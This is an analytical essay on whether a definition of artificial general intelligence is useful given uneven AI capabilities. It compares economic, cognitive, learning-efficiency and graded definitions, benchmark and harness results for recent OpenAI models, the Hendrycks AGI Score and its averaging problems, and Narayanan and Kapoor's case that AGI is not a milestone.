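# Is a definition of AGI useful to businesses, governments and society when AI capabilities are uneven?

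## What AGI definitions say and why uneven capabilities pull them apart

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence with broad ability at roughly the human level. Definitions differ on how broad that ability must be, which humans set the standard and which tasks count. These differences did little harm while only a small research community used the term. Since then, companies have written AGI into their missions and contracts, forecasters have predicted when it will arrive, and governments have begun to debate preparing for it. Many people now need to know whether a particular system qualifies, or whether that question is worth asking.

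The term "AGI" arose as a contrast to the narrow AI of the early 2000s, when one program could play chess and another could help diagnose disease, but neither could do the other's task. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term in 2007 at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. In the same year, Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the idea more exactly as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as quoted in Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*.

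That formula includes no comparison with humans and no threshold. It describes a scale on which systems can vary in breadth and in other ways. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were broad but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because breadth was what mattered. Goertzel himself calls the human level "an arbitrary point", but most later definitions set the threshold there. Todd supports that choice by arguing that a system with narrower abilities than a person's remains a tool that makes people more productive, whereas one that could do almost everything a person can do would be closer to an addition to the workforce, with quite different economic effects.

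### Four kinds of definition

The best-known economic definition of AGI is in the Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, separates two requirements: the system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing every step. Because the definition covers only "most" work, a system could fail completely at a large minority of jobs and still qualify. But "outperform" is a demanding standard, which Todd reads to mean that an employer filling almost any post would have to prefer the machine.

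Under cognitive definitions, a skill that nobody would pay for can count as much as one that earns a salary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty others, uses a well-educated adult as the standard. In Todd's condensed wording, a system that meets it "matches human cognitive versatility across 10 key capabilities", including memory and visual processing.

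Another approach to defining AGI focuses more on how quickly a system learns than on what it can do. Its best-known advocate is François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs those tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Stored knowledge does not count under this definition, so a system that has learned every law textbook may still fail if it needs a thousand moves for an unfamiliar game that takes a person thirty.

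*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, defined AGI by performance across "a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones". Metacognitive tasks involve thinking about one's own thinking, such as planning or judging how far to trust one's own answer. The paper compares a system with people who are skilled at each task, which sets a much higher standard than comparing it with the general public. According to Todd's summary of the scale, a "competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled people, an "expert" AGI reaches the 90th, and a superintelligent system outperforms everyone. An "emerging" level sits below these. The definition therefore grades systems by how well they perform and over how many tasks, instead of only classing them as AGI or not.

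Looser definitions are also in use, sometimes by the same organisation. The Next Web, in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which omits the Charter's criteria of autonomy and economic value. The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, uses four stages. A system enters the first when it works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which is nearly the opposite of the Charter's "highly autonomous".

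### Uneven capabilities

All these definitions cause much more trouble because machines, unlike children, do not get better at most things at once. Current systems have uneven, or "jagged", capabilities. They are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and it is hard to guess from outside which tasks are which.

GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July 2026, is one example of uneven capabilities. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions and that ordinary people can work out. The test conditions were partly responsible. When OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, its score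 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. That was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates the average human tester scored on those games. Scores reflect the number of moves used, so a person can finish a game and still score below 100%.

GPT-6 Astra, which replaced Sol in September 2026, has different strengths and weaknesses but is no less uneven. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Business Standard reports that it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete a multi-step office workflow. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra had regressed in banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

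Percentages from different tests are not directly comparable, and 41% on a very hard test might be more than most people would score. A low score shows subhuman ability only if someone has also tested humans, as ARC Prize has.

The gaps also change over time. Before Astra's release, Todd wrote that the models of the day were worse than almost anyone at organising a job that takes more than a couple of days, simple web navigation, and running a vending machine while someone tries to cheat it. They also could not finish a Pokémon game that children finish, he wrote. By July, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed using only the screen images. Any list of weaknesses goes out of date quickly, but so far new lists have replaced the old ones. In April 2025, the business professor Ethan Mollick had suggested the label "Jagged AGI" for systems that were superhuman in enough areas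 to change how people work, yet too unreliable to use without human expertise (quoted in Willison, 2025).

When AI capabilities are uneven, AI can meet different definitions of AGI years apart. Suppose intelligence consisted of five abilities, and machines reached the human level in them in 2024, 2025, 2026, 2030 and 2036. (These dates are invented.) In 2026, AI would meet a definition that requires most of the abilities, but it wouldn't meet one that requires all of them until 2036. If machines had reached the human level in all five in 2027, they would have met both definitions that year, and there would have been little reason to argue over the wording. In general, the date for "most" is the middle date and the date for "all" is the latest, so the gap between them grows as the dates spread out.

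Real definitions spread the dates further apart. The Charter weights tasks by economic value, so a different ability falls in the middle. It also requires autonomy, which may come later than skill. Comparing systems with skilled professionals instead of typical adults makes every date later, though by different amounts for different tasks. Learning efficiency is not one of the listed tasks, so a system might reach the human level in all five abilities through enormous training and still learn a sixth very slowly.

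### GPT-6 Astra against the definitions

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Its launch materials do not formally claim that the company has reached AGI. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the press briefing that he personally believed it had, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". The Next Web, citing the Washington Post, quotes him as saying "I think we're there." In the spring, according to R&D World, he had put himself at "70 to 80% there" while conceding that the technology was "very jagged". In an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI a "blurry thing" and thought that most people's threshold would fall between the previous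 model and the next one.

Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived with Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). It was his second such announcement of the year, after one in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*). R&D World noted that his working definition of AGI in March was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

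The AGI Society, a research body with its own conference and journal on the subject, examined both September claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026). It found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Society therefore compared Astra's published results with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades, beginning with Alan Turing's imitation game. It concluded that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. It also warned against crediting one system with another's work. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only formalised and checked the result.

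What happens, then, if one supplies the definitions that Brockman and Huang left out?

On the evidence published so far, Astra does not meet the Charter's economic definition of AGI. The most relevant figures are OpenAI's own, reported by Business Standard. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating whole workflows. These results show real progress towards autonomy, but they cover only work done at a computer, and none compares Astra with the people now paid to do that work. The lowest score, for whole workflows, is also the one closest to what the Charter means by "highly autonomous".

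The learning-efficiency definition gives Astra its best case, and also the most disputed number of the launch. ARC Prize ran the model on ARC-AGI-3 twice, with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and determines what it can remember. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed: it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between one request and the next, and it condenses long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. Some of the results, with the cost of each run, were these:

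| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none" than it did at maximum effort without the adapter. Memory evidently mattered more than the amount of thinking. OpenAI had described the mechanism in July, when it looked into Sol's poor results. The test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the software deleted the oldest part of it too.

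The two scores measure different things. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapter shows what the model can do with the memory features its maker built for it. The Next Web found that reports, including its own, had mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large jump from 7.8%. Human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so in that respect the adapter is arguably closer to how people play. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, deciding for itself what is worth noting, which Astra does not yet do.

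This disagreement has a long history in intelligence testing. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns of false negatives, where a test taker does badly because the procedure is unfamiliar, and false positives, such as Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its audience. The 62.7% may understate what Astra can learn, and the 99.9% would overstate it if taken as a measure of general learning ability.

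With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but states that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures one very specific part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test. It is also unclear what should count as "efficiently". Astra uses few moves, but Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet first. By that standard, no current language model comes close to a person's efficiency.

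The cognitive definition does not settle whether Astra is AGI. Astra is far better at mathematics than a well-educated adult, but the definition requires every capability on its list, and strength in one cannot make up for a missing result in another. A stricter list suggests that Astra is not AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage once proposed ten very different tasks and, according to the AGI Society, took success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Marcus credits Astra with one or two. Marcus is scoring his own test and has a position to defend, but his count is far short of eight.

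Google DeepMind's scale assigns a grade that depends heavily on the weaker tasks. Todd notes that the 2025 update of the paper rated the systems of its day "emerging", not "competent". Astra would surely rank as expert in mathematics, but the scale also counts metacognition, where Astra appears weaker. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra on its knowledge test, down from 92% for Sol, according to The Next Web. A model that states falsehoods so often is not judging its own confidence as a skilled professional would. No published result places Astra at the median of skilled people across a wide range of tasks.

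If breadth alone is the criterion, as Agüera y Arcas holds, Astra is certainly AGI, but so were the models of 2023, some years before the September announcement. Astra also meets the criteria for Forrester's first stage. Brockman and Huang may therefore each be right by some definition, which is why their statements settle little.

### Four tests for a definition that someone will act on

A vague term does little harm in conversation, but it can cause problems when a payment, a legal duty or a hiring plan depends on it. A definition of AGI meant for such uses should pass four tests.

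One criterion for a definition is whether people other than the developer can observe that a system has met it. Brockman's invitation to decide for oneself fails it, since two honest readers may decide differently and neither can show the other to be wrong. ARC Prize's result does much better because an outside body ran the test, published the conditions and the cost of each run, and explained why the two numbers differ.

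A definition of AGI can be measurable and still measure the wrong thing. It should also track the consequence that people care about, whether that is lost jobs, dangerous misuse or faster science. One model plays closed puzzle games almost perfectly but scores 41.4% on office workflows, so an employer who planned redundancies around its puzzle scores would be making a mistake. If AI stays uneven well into the period when it transforms society, as the policy researcher Helen Toner has argued, the consequences could also arrive before AI meets the definition.

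The third issue is timing. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Brockman at the launch imagining people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI had really been created. He guessed that the answer would be about now. A milestone that people can recognise only in hindsight is useful to historians, but it comes too late to help anyone prepare. By contrast, OpenAI's internal threshold for "critical" cybersecurity ability concerns one kind of harm and doesn't refer to general intelligence. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model could reach that level.

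Finally, a definition should be hard to manipulate, especially by those who gain from the answer, such as OpenAI, which sells Astra, and Nvidia, which sells the chips Astra was trained on. The choice of harness alone moved one score by 37 points. A harness built by Nvidia took a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level, according to The Next Web. The same article cites Fortune's finding that OpenAI altered five published figures after the launch. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% within the day and later back to 4.2%. Not every change favoured Astra, and one industry researcher told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a release. The changes may well be innocent, but if a contract or statute had depended on such a figure, the result would have changed within the day.

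## The case that a precise definition is needed

Brockman could leave users to decide whether Astra was AGI because nobody had fixed in advance what would count. People who want a precise definition propose writing the criterion down before the system exists, in enough detail that an outsider can apply it, and not changing it afterwards.

One benefit of a precise definition is that people could test a claim that AGI has arrived and might find it false. Within hours of Huang's announcement in September, Marcus said it came with "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester reports, and called it an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". If Huang had named a test, others could have run it, and either he or his critics would have had to back down.

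A vague standard is also easy to change. A company can lower it to announce a success, or raise it when reaching AGI would cost money. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) complain of a "constantly moving goalpost", with the criteria changing each time AI masters something that seemed to need a human mind, such as mathematics or art. Critics can change the standard too. Marcus is one of that paper's thirty-three authors, but he judged Astra against the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, and Forrester thinks several of those look more like superintelligence than AGI.

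In August 2025, a year before Astra, Forrester set self-learning, collaboration and tool-building as its criteria for AGI. In September 2026 it judged that Astra had only just passed two of the three and called collaboration "the thin leg", but still declared that AGI had arrived. The criteria had no pass marks, so the verdict still depended heavily on Forrester's judgment.

Forecasts of AGI also need a shared definition before anyone can judge them against each other. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) compares several predictions. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put AGI about a decade away. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026, and his co-founder Jack Clark expected AI to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in many disciplines by the end of 2026 or 2027. The three men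 may be predicting different events, in which case they could all be right.

Ordinary arguments about AGI go wrong for the same reason. A forum post, *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, objects to the demand that AGI do anything any human can do. Such a system would need the abilities of a genius, so AGI looks very distant by a standard that almost nobody meets. One reader replied that a definition that *includes* most humans is the bad one, because after years of reading that AGI might kill everyone, people will take the word to mean a system that dangerous. The two disagreed about what the word should be used to warn people about, not about what current models can do.

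Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried to show how much depends on which definition of AGI is used. The paper tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, the claim could be confirmed only under the one based on task performance. It was not confirmed under three others, and under the economic family it could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the results illustrate how much the definition matters more than they measure it.

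All this shows that anyone who announces or predicts AGI should state a criterion, but not that everyone should use the same one. Karpathy and Clark could each publish their own. Aguilera Briones doubts that more evidence about AI will ever settle the debate, because the rival definitions rest on different values. The case for a single definition is stronger if it can be based on something outside the debate. Hendrycks and colleagues propose basing it on the human mind, as psychologists have measured it.

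### A definition built from human intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues require an AGI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of how human mental abilities fit together.

The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. If people who are good at one kind of number puzzle are usually good at the others, researchers treat the puzzles as signs of one underlying ability. More than a century of such work has produced a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. One good reason to keep the broad abilities separate is that they change differently with age. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in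 *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, note that reasoning in unfamiliar situations peaks in early adulthood and then declines, while acquired knowledge holds steady or grows into old age. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence and say that almost all the major clinical tests now follow it, explicitly or not. They also cite published criticism of it.

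From the broad abilities they derive ten domains, each worth 10% of a total "AGI Score". A system that scores 100% is AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6% | 10% |
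| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
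| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain consists of narrower abilities worth a few points each, usually with sample questions and sometimes with a pass mark. In science, for instance, a system earns one point for a top mark in the American Advanced Placement exam in physics, chemistry or biology, and a second and final point for a top mark in another of these subjects. A top mark often puts a pupil at about the 80th percentile or higher. In writing, a score of four out of six on the essay section of the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools, is enough for all three points. Other tasks come from psychology, such as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test taker has to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 got no points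 for this ability.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which requires more than an ordinary education or a degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of this standard even though it is named after them, so the forum post's complaint applies to some extent here too.

The paper deliberately avoids tying its definition to a fixed set of questions. AI companies sometimes train their models on material very close to a well-known test, so a high score may reflect preparation more than ability. The paper advises evaluators to rephrase questions and to use better tests as they appear, and it usually treats a pass on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient. This should help the definition last, but it requires graders to use judgement, and the paper accepts that different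 people may give the same system different totals. The definition is much more precise about what to assess than about the final number. That may be enough for a scientific argument, but two parties to a contract could still grade the same model differently.

The score of zero for long-term memory storage is probably the most informative result. Companies freeze a model's internal settings after training, so it can't learn anything lasting from the people who use it. Developers work around this by giving the model a huge amount of text at once, such as all the code for a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds that use a strength to make up for a weakness "capability contortions". They argue that this one takes a lot of computing power and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

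No 2026 model seems to have an official score. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to beat GPT-5's 57% when running inside agent software, especially on memory, but gave no figure. Astra's success in research mathematics would not earn it more points than GPT-5 in that domain, because GPT-5 already had full marks there and the scale stops at the human level. Forrester observes that what Astra learned during the ARC-AGI-3 games disappeared at the end of each run, which suggests that it would still do badly on long-term storage.

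A precise definition helps hold people to account only if someone keeps applying it. In October 2025, "A Definition of AGI" called a score of 100% unlikely within the next year. That year is almost over and the forecast was very probably right, but nobody has published the scores that would confirm it.

### What the average hides

When an evaluator averages scores from ten domains, a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. A system that scores 60% in every domain has the same average as one that scores 100% in six and 0% in four, but they would be very different to work with. The first would be mediocre at everything, while the second might write brilliantly but be unable to remember its work the next day.

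The geometric mean separates the two systems. To calculate it, one multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, rather than adding them and dividing by ten. The first system still gets 60%, but the second gets 0% because one zero makes the product zero.

Both calculations belong to a family called the generalised mean:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and the exponent p determines how much a weakness counts. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. With p = 0.5, it averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. For the second system, the roots are six ones and four zeros, which average 0.6, and squaring that gives 36%. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches zero the result approaches the geometric mean. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes weaknesses more, and as p falls further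 the result approaches the lowest score.

| Exponent | 60% in all ten | 100% in six, 0% in four | 100% in nine, 10% in one | GPT-5's domain scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 60% | 60% | 91% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 36% | 87% | 49% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 60% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 60% | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| Towards −∞ (lowest score) | 60% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, used this formula to rescore GPT-4 and GPT-5. He argues that a generally intelligent system must be competent in every essential domain, because reasoning depends on working memory, learning depends on lasting storage, and the weakest component often limits a complex machine. Since no single exponent is obviously correct, he averages the results for all exponents from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. His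 starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the total in the table of domains.

The new figures also have problems. GPT-5 scores zero in one domain, so its geometric mean should be zero, but Fourati reports 16% because he replaces each zero with one-millionth of the human level. If he had used one-thousandth, the result would have been about 31%.

Strict averages, such as the geometric mean, also exaggerate change at the bottom of the scale. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on long-term storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%. Anyone following only the geometric mean would greatly overestimate the improvement.

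The result also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. When Fourati takes the geometric mean inside each domain, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning drops from 70% to 5%, because it failed one of the domain's five skills. He takes this as a sign that the original scores are inflated. But by the same reasoning, a tone-deaf adult would have almost no ability to process sound. Fourati also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on a hard reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the lower figure, since the percentages measure different things.

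Hendrycks and colleagues had already acknowledged that the total could mislead. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but would have a form of amnesia because it scores zero on long-term memory storage. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total, and Fourati also thinks no single number is enough.

Their definition of AGI avoids the averaging problem, because a system can reach a total of 100% only by reaching 100% in every domain, where every version of the mean gives the same answer. The choice of mean does affect statements about progress and any threshold below 100%. Khoja and Hiscott present GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI, but they also write that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link, and by that standard GPT-5 had made hardly any progress.

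Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When AI Frontiers reposted his essay with Hiscott, Khoja added that the latest models had made him more confident. His threshold is sensible because it rules out a zero in any domain, since nine perfect domains add up to only 90%. But a model with full marks elsewhere could still pass with a little over half marks for long-term storage, and many people would hesitate to call that model human-level.

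### Whether the score measures the right thing

A more basic worry is that tests designed for people may measure something else in machines. Human abilities tend to go together, so testing one helps predict the others. Someone who has mastered calculus can almost certainly remember a conversation from yesterday. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory storage, so the pattern that justifies testing people this way doesn't fully hold for machines.

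Khoja and Hiscott give a good example, although they use it to argue that the remaining gaps are tractable. Raven's Progressive Matrices is an IQ test in which people complete patterns of shapes. Leading models score 15 to 40 points higher when given a written description of each puzzle instead of the picture. A low score on the usual version would suggest weak reasoning in a person, but in these models it largely reflects weak vision. In another case, an engineer enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic, and the models did much worse.

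Hendrycks and colleagues test many narrow abilities separately, because a machine may pass a broad test in an unexpected way. They also cite research showing that AI systems' scores on a variety of tests rise with the computing power used to train them. That suggests some common factor in machines too, but it doesn't show that this is the same factor psychologists found in people.

The definition is easier to defend if it is a checklist of what an educated adult can do, because a checklist makes no assumption about how a machine's abilities fit together. But CHC theory then gives less assurance that the list is complete for machines, which may lack abilities that every human test taker has. Todd guesses that even a score of 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities will be hard to turn into a benchmark.

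The weights are easier to criticise. "A Definition of AGI" weights all domains equally to favour breadth, and acknowledges that this is one possible choice among many. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up half of the total, GPT-5 would score 68%. If the three memory domains made up half, it would score 48%. But no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain. The weights mainly affect claims about how far away AGI is. They don't affect what counts as AGI, as long as each domain has some weight, because a score of 100% still requires full marks in every domain.

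The choice of domains matters more. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory but keeps only five domains, and gives half of the total to sensorimotor ability on the grounds that the body is central to human thought. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Both choices are defensible, but a chatbot that could do everything on the Hendrycks list and had no sensorimotor ability would count as AGI under the Hendrycks definition while scoring at most 50% on the LAPITHS scale.

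The last objection is that a precise score may be a poor guide to AI's effects on jobs or its dangers. *A Definition of AGI* largely accepts this, stating that its AGI Score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. It also rejects defining AGI by the money it makes, since a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. For economic and safety questions, it offers separate terms. "Replacement AI" performs almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. "Recursive AI" can carry out all of AI research without human help. "Pandemic AI" can engineer and produce a new pathogen, and "Cyberwarfare AI" can plan and carry out complex attacks on infrastructure such as power grids.

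This keeps the definition of AGI clean, but businesses and governments learn much less from it than they hoped. The individual scores are still of some use, since an employer who sees a zero for long-term storage knows that the system won't pick up the habits of the office as a new colleague would. The employer learns much less from the total, and a security agency gets no warning from it. An AI could fail every test of musical judgement, forget each conversation as soon as it ended and still be able to shut down a power grid. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such a system may arrive before AGI does.

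## The case that no single AGI milestone is useful

If an AI could shut down a power grid years before it met a careful definition of AGI, a government that waited for AGI before acting would act too late. Some writers conclude that nobody should treat AGI as a milestone. They give two reasons, which people often confuse.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that the arrival of AGI would change little even if everyone agreed on what it was. Toner thinks that some kinds of advanced AI could change the world abruptly, but that listeners can no longer tell from the word "AGI" which kind a speaker means. A definition that everybody accepted would resolve Toner's objection but not Narayanan and Kapoor's. Evidence that AI transforms economies within months would rebut Narayanan and Kapoor, but the meaning of "AGI" would still be unclear.

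### Why an agreed definition might change nothing

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AGI is not a milestone* in May 2025. OpenAI had just released o3, a model that could search the web and use other software while it reasoned, and some commentators were calling it AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a company's declaration of AGI, by whatever definition, is "not an actionable event". They argued that it would give businesses, developers and policymakers no reason to act differently the next day.

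Narayanan and Kapoor mainly contrast AGI with nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb, had a real milestone because nobody could doubt that an explosion had happened, and because the bomb immediately affected the war and then relations between states. They expect AGI to lack both properties, because no level of ability stands out from the level just below it, and even a very capable system does little until people put it to use.

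They imagine a successor to o3 that has the same design but is far more competent. It always finds the right web page, and it can download and run any program it needs. If asked to play chess, it downloads a chess engine and beats everyone. Such a system would arguably be AGI, since many definitions require only that it outperform people at a wide variety of tasks. But it could not learn a lasting skill from experience without retraining, and they expect it would fail badly at many real jobs.

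A deeper problem is that people care about AGI because of its effects, but a company has to judge whether a system qualifies by examining the system. OpenAI's Charter seems to address this by defining AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this describes the state of the world, which depends on much more than the AI. For example, a medical researcher may run large trials on people. They argue that society should not and will not let an AI do that on its own, so AI cannot do the whole job, however capable it becomes. Anyone can run a laboratory test on the day a system is released, but the result is a poor guide to what will happen in hospitals and offices. They conclude that people could identify AGI only in retrospect.

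Much of the delay comes from diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. Companies have to build usable products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments have to settle the rules. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread this way. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3%, though it was remarkable for how long it lasted. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that AGI would cause sudden mass unemployment. When machines make a task cheap, the task loses value and people move to work that machines can't yet do.

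They apply the same reasoning to the rivalry between the United States and China. They argue that secrets don't last because hundreds of thousands of specialists know how to build AI models, and in 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind. They also argue, following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, that a country gains more by using AI well than by inventing it first.

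Slow diffusion is less reassuring about safety, because a dangerous system could cause harm before businesses adopt it. On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, or how well a system solves the tasks it receives, from power, or what it can change in the world. Their example is Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI", the term he uses to avoid "AGI". The description includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, but also ordering materials and directing experiments, which an AI can do only if people give it accounts and authority. People can withhold both, however capable the AI is, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no critical point beyond which human control becomes impossible.

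They advise businesses to run careful experiments on their own processes before relying on AI, and to distrust any promise of a "drop-in" replacement for an employee. Companies that build AI products should learn what holds back the use of AI in each trade. Programmers, for instance, need to check AI-written code, and editors such as Cursor help them do so at different levels of detail. Governments should help existing AI spread safely. A "Manhattan Project for AGI" would be a mistake, because nobody could tell when it had finished or how much more to spend.

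### How well the argument has aged

Huang's announcement in September 2026 was a rough test of the claim about actionable events. Roytburg reports that Nvidia's shares fell by 2% when American markets reopened after the holiday weekend. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose by 15%, but the analyst Gil Luria attributed that to Astra having returned OpenAI to the lead, not to the use of the term AGI.

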